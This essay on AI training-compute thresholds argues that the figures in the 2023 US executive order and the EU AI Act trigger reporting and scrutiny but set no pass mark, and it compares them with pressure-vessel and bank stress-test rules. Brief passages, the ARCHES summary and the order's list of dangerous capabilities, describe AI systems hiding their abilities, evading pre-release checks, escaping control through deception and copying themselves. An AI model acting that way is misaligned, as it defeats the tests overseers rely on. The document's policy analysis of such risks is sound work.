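# Training-compute thresholds as triggers for scrutiny rather than safety standards

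## Training compute and the demand for a safety standard

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on extra duties, such as reporting the model to a government or testing it for dangerous abilities. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one at 10^25. An official with the developer's records can check whether any model exceeds the threshold. But the threshold does not describe what a safe model is, and some researchers had been saying for years that nobody could describe one.

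### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers, performed in training an AI model. Most of these operations use numbers with a movable decimal point, so the usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation.

Training compute is a total number of operations, but people often mistake it for a speed because chip makers advertise operations per second and abbreviate them almost identically. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through the arithmetic for one chip. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations. Real training runs take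 longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Outsiders rarely have a log of every chip, and there is a shortcut that needs only two facts about the model. A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the standard design,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

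The 6 is the number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, making two operations. In the backward pass, it works out how to change the parameters so that the prediction would have been better. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains that the backward pass involves two calculations, each requiring about as much computation as the forward pass, which brings the total to six operations. OpenAI's researchers left out attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, because it typically took less than 10% of the total computation in the models they were analysing.

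So the formula is rough, but it makes the same approximations for everyone. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) prefers it for that reason to measured chip time, which varies with details of the software. Regulators use both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports two worked examples from the European Commission. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 operations, exactly what the formula yields. The other example starts from the hardware and converts 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips into 6.5 × 10^23 operations, or about 490 trillion operations a second for each chip.

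In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters sit in separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists a model named Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them on each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, roughly thirty times as much, and would wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

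A model's size alone doesn't determine its training compute either. The same table lists two models with 8 billion parameters each, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 36 trillion, and the second took about 36 times as much compute. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes compute as a combined measure of model size and dataset size.

Three invented models illustrate the legal thresholds. All three use every parameter on every token. Model A's training compute is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion training tokens, and the same formula applies to the other two.

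| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| B | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| C | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

These totals cover pre-training, the long first stage in which the model processes a large body of text. Developers usually train the model further, for instance through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the compute for reinforcement learning separately. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, checking it against a reference copy of the model takes another two, and the training step takes the usual six, for a total of ten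 (eight if there is no reference copy). If Model A's developer ran reinforcement learning over 1 trillion generated tokens, that would add 7 × 10^23 operations, or 11%. Model A would need more than 5 trillion generated tokens to exceed 10^25 operations.

Whoever writes the law decides whether those operations count. Heim and Koessler advised leaving them out, partly because fine-tuning, as such later training is generally called, usually added only around 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. They also noted that no standard method of measurement existed. The choice doesn't matter for Model C, which is far above both thresholds, but it could determine whether a model at 9 × 10^24 crosses one.

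### Why more compute has tended to mean more capable models

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token. A model with more parameters can hold more of the patterns in its training text, and one that processes more text has more patterns to draw on. Both require more operations. Researchers found that the error in these predictions, called the loss, falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern they named a scaling law. Practical abilities have improved less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and that the ability appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Still, the overall trend is strong. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.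 With developer and release period held constant, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but across all 809 models it explained only 32% of the variation, which is one reason to doubt that compute alone can identify dangerous models.

### Nothing to enforce

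A regulator who knows that Model C is probably very capable still does not know whether anyone should be allowed to release it. Some of the researchers most worried about advanced AI had pointed out this problem well before governments began counting training operations, and they doubted that a law could solve it.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell considered a rule that "AI systems must be safe and controllable". Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a widely used AI textbook, concluded that the rule "would carry no weight" because the terms had no precise meaning yet and engineers had no widely known method for making a system safe and controllable.

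The first of these seems the more damaging. Governments sometimes set a limit before industry knows how to meet it, which gives companies a reason to find out. This can work for exhaust fumes because an inspector can measure them. An inspector who had to decide whether Model B was "controllable" would have no way to measure that, and could not say afterwards whether the developer had complied.

Russell accepted regulation and thought it inevitable. He noted that narrower rules already existed, such as a California law against AI systems impersonating humans in certain circumstances. If research went well, he said, governments could require AI software to conform to approved design templates. Vendors could propose new templates if they proved that these met the requirements for safety and control, which by then would be well defined. In 2019 he complained that this last step had not happened.

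*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) helps explain why a safety test is hard to write. It describes two ways a well-meaning team could release a catastrophic system by mistake. The team might not realise that the system was so powerful that people could no longer stop its effects on the world, or it might know this and wrongly believe that the system's behaviour would remain compatible with human survival. Critch and Krueger argue that avoiding either mistake requires a rigorous science of recognising such systems. They add that, unlike an ordinary product, a system might behave in ways that hide its abilities. This could happen without anyone intending it: if developers keep discarding the versions that look dangerous, the remaining versions may include some that only look harmless. A system capable of planning might also learn to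 get around the checks it must pass before release. In either case, passing the test would be weak evidence of safety, especially for the systems that matter most.

A safety test would also have to be very strict. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) calculated that if people around the world take some risky action with AI a million times, we need to be about 99.99994% sure of each one to be just 55% sure that none ends in disaster. By the usual statistical rule, a thousand trials without a failure exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%, which is some 5,000 times the rate this calculation allows. Even that assumes conditions outside the laboratory match those inside it, which Critch doubted.

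The same essay contains the best-known version of the political argument. Critch used the phrase "governance demands" for social and political pressure on AI developers to bring about or avoid some large-scale effect. He thought governing bodies often can't viably demand a solution to a problem until there has been some technical progress on it, because a law or professional standard usually has to look achievable to pass. Large companies can easily maintain that a demand is impossible to meet, and therefore illegitimate, if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but this is harder if the technique already exists.

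This is a generalisation about what often or usually happens in politics, which is weaker than the claim that governments may demand only what is feasible. Critch concluded from it that computer scientists should work out in advance what governments will need to ask for, and publish honest partial solutions so that the request looks reasonable when it comes. He wanted more governance and thought that missing techniques were delaying it.

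In a reply on the essay's original page, Daniel Filan objected that Critch trusted the demands themselves too much. Regulators can fall under the influence of the companies they oversee, and their rules may be lenient to incumbents and harsh to newcomers. Critch answered with the example of the EU's data protection law, which he valued less for its details than for starting a process in which governments weigh in on how technology companies design their systems. This is in slight tension with his main argument. If an imperfect law can be worth having because it starts that process, governments need not wait for a finished science of safety before they legislate, and a crude measure might be a sensible place to begin.

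Others doubted that waiting would help. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can fully control advanced AI, so the best anyone can hope for is "safer" AI. If so, no one could certify an advanced AI as perfectly safe, but a safety standard might still be possible, since engineers routinely approve bridges and aircraft that have a small chance of failing. Yampolskiy replies that even a small chance is too much when humanity itself could be lost. The disagreement is then about how much risk to accept, which a better test would not resolve.

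This complaint continued into 2024. In July 2023, three months before the executive order, Russell told the US Senate that the internal workings of large language models were unknown and that this caused severe problems for safety and regulation, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). A year later, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2024) wrote in *When Code Isn't Law* that regulators cannot directly analyse such systems or audit them against regulations, because their behaviour emerges from training and no one designs it line by line. They still thought it would be a mistake to abandon the expert-agency model, which had worked for aviation and nuclear power.

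Russell often uses aviation as a comparison. ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes him on the airworthiness certificate that an aeroplane must have before anyone can sell it. The certificate depends on requirements that engineers can test a wing against, and that a wing can fail. Compute thresholds gave governments something precise to enforce, unlike the phrase "safe and controllable", but they don't test whether a model is safe. Model C's training compute of 1.2 × 10^26 puts it above the thresholds in both the executive order and the AI Act. Nobody could tell from that figure whether the model was fit to release.

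## What a trigger decides and what a safety standard decides

Anyone drafting a safety law must decide whom it covers, what those people must do, and what result is good enough. These decisions are easy to confuse with one another, especially when two of them are numbers.

A trigger is a condition that determines whom a legal duty applies to. It does not specify what result would be acceptable. A safety standard is a requirement used to judge whether a particular model, boiler or bank is safe enough, so it has to include an acceptance criterion, which is a stated level of risk or a test result at which people may go ahead. The law can impose duties such as testing or keeping records with or without a standard.

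Lawmakers have long written triggers and standards into the same laws, such as the rules for compressed gas tanks and for large banks.

### Pressure vessels

The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) covers tanks, boilers, pipes and similar equipment designed for more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric pressure. To find out whether a gas tank must meet the full safety requirements, its manufacturer multiplies the maximum pressure in bar by the volume in litres. For a tank larger than one litre, the full requirements apply above 50 bar-litres if the gas is harmless, and above 25 if it is flammable, toxic or otherwise dangerous. A tank designed for very high pressure must meet them whatever its volume.

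A 10-litre tank that holds argon at up to 4 bar comes to 40 bar-litres, which is below the threshold. At 6 bar it comes to 60, which is above. If the tank holds hydrogen, which is flammable, it is above the threshold even at 4 bar. The manufacturer can work all this out before building the tank.

A bar-litre is a unit of energy, equal to 100 joules, so multiplying pressure by volume gives a rough estimate of how much energy the gas would release if the tank burst. Harmless liquids barely compress and store much less energy, so their threshold is much higher, at 10,000 bar-litres. The calculation gives an idea of how bad a burst would be, but it leaves out the steel, the welds and the thickness of the wall, which determine how likely one is.

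A separate list of safety requirements covers those matters, with its own numbers. For most ferritic steels, which include ordinary structural steel, the steady stress in the wall may not exceed the lower of two limits: two thirds of the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, or five twelfths of the stress at which it breaks. If a steel starts to deform permanently at 240 megapascals and breaks at 360, the limits are 160 and 150, so the designer must keep to 150. The finished tank must then pass a pressure test, normally with water, at no less than 1.43 times its maximum pressure. The argon tank designed for 6 bar would have to withstand at least 8.58 bar.

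Manufacturers may depart from these figures if they can show that their design is equally safe overall. For smaller vessels, they may also prove a design by experiment instead of calculation, but they must write down the "criteria for acceptance or refusal" before the test begins.

The directive also sorts equipment above the threshold into four categories of rising hazard, which determine who checks it and how. In the lowest category, the manufacturer inspects its own work and declares on its own responsibility that the tank complies. In the higher categories, an independent body takes part in the checking. The limits on stress in the steel, however, are the same in all four.

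### Banks

After the financial crisis of 2007–09, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The statute, listed in the US Code as *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, selects them by size. It sets stricter rules for bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) with at least $250 billion in assets. The threshold for stress tests is lower, at $100 billion. According to tables from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, companies with $250 billion or more take the test every year, and most of those between $100 billion and $250 billion take it every two years.

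Total assets are a rough guide to how much damage a bank's failure would do, as bar-litres are for a tank. A stress test helps to show how likely that failure is. The Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and calculates what it would do to each bank's capital. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, share prices fall by 58% and house prices fall by 30%. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses as a percentage of the bank's assets, adjusted for risk. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that the 32 banks in the test would together lose nearly $708 billion, and that their combined ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% at its lowest. Each bank stayed above the 4.5% minimum.

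A bank had to take the test if it was above the size threshold, but its size was not evidence that it was unsound. All 32 banks were above the threshold, and they all passed.

In practice each bank needs more than 4.5%, and the $100 billion threshold doesn't determine how much more. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) adds a buffer of at least 2.5%, which depends partly on the bank's stress test results, and a surcharge for banks that matter to the global financial system. American Express needs 7.0% in total and JPMorgan Chase 11.5%. DB USA, the American arm of Deutsche Bank, needs 16.0%, because its buffer alone is 11.5%.

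| | Gas tanks in the EU | Large banks in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | Tanks over 1 litre and over 25 or 50 bar-litres, depending on the gas | Bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets |
| What must they do? | Calculate or test the design, document it, test the finished tank | Supply data for the stress test, hold enough capital |
| What result is good enough? | Stress within a fixed fraction of the steel's strength; a test at 1.43 times maximum pressure or more | A capital ratio of at least 4.5%, plus the bank's own buffer and any surcharge |

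Officials can change the trigger and the standard separately. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve voted 6–1 in September 2026 to average each bank's stress test results over two years. The change should make capital buffers steadier, and it doesn't affect which banks take the test. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* describes a plan to update the fixed dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's own rules using a five-year indexing mechanism. Such an update changes which banks a rule covers but not how much capital it requires.

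### Covering too much or too little

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the reason for that plan in testimony on December 1, 2026. Prices and the economy grow while a dollar threshold stays fixed, so a rule can become a heavier burden on a bank whose relative size, complexity and risk have not changed. Bowman said some of the thresholds were four decades old. A bank that crosses one through inflation alone has not become more dangerous, and officials don't have to claim that it has, but it still goes through an examination it didn't need.

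A trigger can also miss the cases that matter. Three large American banks failed in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks*, Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that most of the stricter rules for large banks had not yet taken effect for it. The other two did not belong to holding companies, so those rules would not have applied to them at any size.

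The threshold only partly explains the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. In its own review, the Federal Reserve first blamed the bank's directors and managers, then supervisors who underestimated the bank's weaknesses and were slow to insist on repairs. It also blamed the looser approach to regulation that followed a 2018 law, which had lowered the standards for such banks. Better coverage would have brought the bank under stricter rules sooner, but supervisors would still have had to enforce them.

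The pressure directive seems to allow for its formula missing things. It puts all portable fire extinguishers, bottles for breathing apparatus and pressure cookers under the full requirements, whatever the formula gives. It also lets the European Commission move other equipment across the threshold for very serious safety reasons.

A trigger isn't a claim about safety, so a badly placed one isn't false, but it wastes money or lets dangerous cases through. A safety standard can be wrong in a stronger sense. If a well-made tank passes every test and then bursts in normal use, the tests were not good enough. When a trigger covers a harmless case, the examination will usually show that the case is harmless, but a dangerous case that the trigger misses may never be examined. How low to set a trigger therefore depends on what the examination costs and how much harm a missed case could do.

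### Compute, capability and risk

There are at least three kinds of AI threshold, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) assign each a different role in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

They want compute thresholds to serve as an initial filter, because a developer can measure training compute easily and forecast it early in a project. But compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and capability is an imperfect guide to how much harm will result, which is what a regulator cares about. They conclude that compute should determine which models get more scrutiny, oversight and some precautions, such as better protection against theft, but not whether a developer may go ahead with something dangerous.

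A capability threshold is a specified level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers run tests called evaluations to find out whether a model has reached it. The harm a model could cause also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are, and how well prepared everyone else is. Koessler and colleagues call capability thresholds the "key trigger" for extra safety measures, but also class them as acceptance criteria. The developer may go ahead if the model is below the threshold, or if it is above and adequate safety measures are in place.

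If that rule specifies which measures are adequate, or a test they must pass, an outsider can check whether the developer has complied, but if it lets the developer decide what is adequate, the developer sets its own standard.

A risk threshold directly limits how likely a given harm may be. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold for AI might prohibit a model from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage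 by more than Y percentage points, but they do not give values for X or Y.

They regard risk thresholds as ideal in principle but do not think anyone should rely on them yet. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about who might attack and how. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and with this much uncertainty it could probably produce one that looks credible. One remedy they propose is to divide the estimate among assessors, so that one estimates the chance that terrorists acquire a pathogen, another the chance that they manage to release it, and so on.

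For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, which then guide everyday decisions. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could contribute to harm and uses the map to estimate the capability at which the risk would become too high. Setting that capability threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at its test results and then decide they are acceptable. The rule that acceptance criteria must be written down before a pressure vessel is tested serves the same purpose.

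Regulators in other fields differ widely on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the limits that regulators in different industries and countries set on accidents killing 1,000 people. A British safety commission accepts a probability of one in a million per year for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office treats one in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The activities differ, but the British body accepts a risk a thousand times higher than one the Swiss body rejects. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make such choices for AI, though companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

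### Hard cases

Whether a threshold works as a trigger depends on what happens when someone crosses it, not on whether it measures computation, capability or risk. Suppose that a developer whose model can break into a well-defended computer network must hire outside testers. This capability threshold is a trigger, because crossing it leads to more testing. If the developer instead may not release the model until it has safeguards that pass a stated test, the same threshold becomes part of a safety standard. A risk threshold can also be a trigger. Koessler and colleagues suggest that exceeding one might oblige a company to run further evaluations or to notify its board or a regulator.

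A ban on every model above 10^26 operations would be a limit, an amount that nobody may exceed, rather than a trigger or a safety standard. Model C, the invented model with a training compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would be illegal, and its developer could do nothing to make it acceptable. A limit defines what is good enough, but by treating the number of operations as if it measured danger. Similarly, if 50 bar-litres were a limit, nobody could sell a diver's 12-litre cylinder at 200 bar (2,400 bar-litres), however strong its steel. Koessler and colleagues reject this use of compute because it is a poor proxy for risk.

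There is still a case for a limit on training compute. Someone who believes, as Roman Yampolskiy does, that nobody can fully control advanced AI may not trust any test to separate safe models from dangerous ones. They might then prefer a crude ban to a test that could fail to prevent a disaster. But anyone who argues for a ban on those grounds should admit that it would probably stop some harmless models too.

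A developer can stay just below a compute threshold by training on slightly less data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 4.2 trillion training tokens takes 1.008 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the European threshold. With 4.1 trillion tokens, it takes 9.84 × 10^24 and falls below. Nobody would expect this reduction of about 2% to make the model noticeably less dangerous. Banks face a similar incentive. In an opinion piece, *Bank asset thresholds are warping America's financial system*, Zywicki (2026) argued that such regulatory "cliffs" distort banks' decisions, using the example of the Durbin Amendment, which restricts the debit-card fees that banks with at least $10 billion in assets can receive.

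Staying below a threshold is legal and may be a sensible way to save money, but it is not evidence of safety, since nobody has examined the model. The European Union's pressure equipment directive addresses this problem. Manufacturers must still build equipment below the threshold safely, following sound engineering practice, and supply adequate instructions, but they may not put the CE marking on it under the directive. That marking is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the applicable EU requirements, so using it here would suggest that the equipment had met requirements that never applied to it.

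The last case is a requirement to test with no standard for passing. Suppose the Federal Reserve simulated a recession every year and published the banks' capital ratios, but had never set a minimum. Investors could use the results to avoid weak banks, and Congress could see trouble coming, but no bank could fail the test. The real test was slightly closer to this in 2026 than usual, because the Federal Reserve had already voted to leave the banks' buffers unchanged until 2027. That year's results therefore did not affect the buffers, though the 4.5% minimum still applied.

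For AI the gap could be much wider. An official might learn that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks and have no agreed figure to compare that with. The results could still alert the government to a danger it had not known about, which is a good reason to collect them. But a developer that ran the tests would have complied fully whether its model completed all of the tasks or none.

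## The duty to report above 10^26 operations in the 2023 US executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI required companies to report test results but did not define a failing result. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and it stayed in force for almost fifteen months. Its first principle was that "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure", which is very close to the rule that Stuart Russell had said would carry no weight. The drafters seem to have seen the difficulty. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, adds in the next sentence that meeting this goal requires standardised evaluations, and later sections tell several agencies to start developing them. While these were being developed, companies building the largest models had to report their activities to the government.

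### A definition by capability and a threshold in operations

Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, mostly without human labelling, and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

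A model meets the definition if someone could easily modify it to do these things, even when its safeguards stop users from doing them. A chatbot that refused every question about pathogens could still be a dual-use foundation model if it could answer them with its safeguards removed.

This is a vague capability threshold. The order doesn't specify how much easier making a weapon must become to count as substantially easier, or what level of hacking counts as high. An official would have had to test a model to find out whether it qualified, but there was no agreed test. The order also required reports from companies that were still planning their models, before there was anything to test.

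Section 4.2(b) of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. Until the secretary defined them, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The order counted integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by switching number formats.

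For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. By the usual formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 1.008 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than the threshold. But that model has far fewer than the "tens of billions" of parameters in section 3(k)'s definition, which also calls for broad data, and few people would call DNA sequences broad data. So the interim thresholds, as worded, covered some models that the definition excluded.

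The threshold also missed some models that the order's definition included. If Model A, the invented model with 70 billion parameters, could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it would fit the definition. But its training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 operations is about a sixteenth of the threshold, so its developer would not have had to report it.

Section 4.2(c) of the order also used computation as a proxy for capability. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model with capabilities that might be useful for malicious hacking. The secretary was to determine which technical conditions identified such a model. Until then, a model would "be considered to have" those capabilities, even if no one had tested it, when it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a fast enough computing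 cluster.

### The threshold for computing clusters

The order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (a group of machines connected to work on one task) to report its existence, location and total computing power. Under the interim conditions, this applied to machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI. Reaching that figure would take about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

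The cluster threshold is a speed, unlike the thresholds for models, which are totals. Dividing one by the other shows how they fit together:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for days. At 40% of that maximum, the same training would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Model C, which needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would take about 35 days. The order therefore required reports on any cluster that could train a model to the reporting threshold in about a month, so officials would learn about the hardware even if its owner had no plans to train such a model.

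A cluster with half the speed, again running at 40% of its peak, could train Model C in about 69 days. An American developer would still have had to report the model, but not the cluster. The interim test for foreign customers was weaker because it required both a large model and a fast cluster. A foreign company could have rented the slower cluster and trained an identical model without meeting the test.

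### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from companies that were developing these models or showed an intent to. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, or parameters, and how they kept them secure, since anyone who copies the weights has the model.

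Finally, companies had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. They also had to describe any measures they had taken to meet safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's results on these tests.

An executive order instructs government agencies, so a president who wants to impose duties on private companies normally needs a power that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software would need to build advanced models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and how well they could resist attack.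 The department added that the government had to prepare the defence industry for the possibility that hostile states or terrorists would use such models to develop weapons.

The reasoning is rather roundabout if the real worry is a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, but it fits the power the department was using. The provision it cited lets the president gather information by demanding reports, inspecting records and taking sworn testimony, including for studies of what the defence industry can do. Even if researchers had known exactly how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the provision would not obviously have allowed the government to forbid the release of a dangerous model. The missing science therefore explains only part of why the order had no acceptance criterion.

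### Test results without a pass mark

The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, 270 days to establish guidelines for red-teaming and launch an initiative to create benchmarks for auditing dangerous capabilities, with the aim of promoting "consensus industry standards". The Department of Energy was to develop tools to evaluate whether models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. None of these instructions required anyone to set a test result at which a developer must stop.

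Reporting was due to begin before the guidance was ready. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself and spread. Since this covered only tests a company "has conducted", a company that had run none would apparently have had no results to report. A duty to report tests can even discourage a company from running them if it suspects the results will be embarrassing.

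The order would have treated the three invented models as follows.

| Model | Training compute | Share of the 10^26 threshold | Report on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% | no |
| B | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36% | no |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% | yes, from the planning stage |

Most surprisingly, Model B's developer would have owed no report on the model, although it might have had to report its cluster. A model of that size could have been among the largest available, since the Commerce Department wrote in September 2024 that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The drafters evidently aimed the threshold at the next generation of models, which gave officials time to prepare but left them without mandatory reports on most models already in use.

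Model C's developer would have had to report its plans before training began. If its testers later found that the model could break into most of the networks they tried and coach a beginner through making a pathogen, the developer would have had to report both findings and anything it had done about them. Section 4.2 would not have prevented it from releasing the model immediately afterward. The developer's duties would have been the same if the testers had found nothing alarming.

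Officials who read the report could have warned hospitals or network operators, or pressured the company to wait. But someone in government would first have had to decide that the findings were bad enough to act on, and the order set no numerical threshold for that decision.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On September 11, it proposed a rule under which its Bureau of Industry and Security, best known for export controls, would conduct the survey regularly.

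Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or acquire a large cluster in the next six months. A notification due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify further points. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying the bureau.

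The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms that can afford hundreds of thousands of chips.

The proposal also settled some measurement questions the order had left open. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third would count as two operations, as in the usual formula. Training would include fine-tuning, which Heim and Koessler had advised leaving out. For clusters, the bureau raised the network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

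The rule repeated the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its duty to notify applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, regardless of the model's capabilities. This made the trigger easier to apply than the order's, and the bureau would ask about capabilities afterwards.

The proposed rule sets no standards for safety or reliability, although the Bureau of Industry and Security, in announcing it, described the reports as vital for ensuring that these technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". The rule lists the topics that the bureau's questions must cover, which are those in the order plus other information about safety, reliability and national security. A company would have breached the rule by answering late or incompletely, but not because of what its answers said about the model.

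Outsiders also could not easily have judged the companies' answers, because the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. Investors, by contrast, can read the results of a bank's stress test.

The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not finalised, based on a copy from November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order itself on January 20, 2025. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later administration could probably ask companies the same questions again. State laws, including California's, still use the figure of 10^26.

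### Classified tests instead of a compute threshold

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) has no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify.

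Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", which they choose with officials. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (2026) |
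|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models; owners of large clusters | Developers of models that the NSA's director designates after classified cyber tests |
| What must they do? | Report training plans, security of the weights and red-teaming results | Nothing; they may offer up to 30 days of early access |
| What result is good enough? | None stated | None stated |

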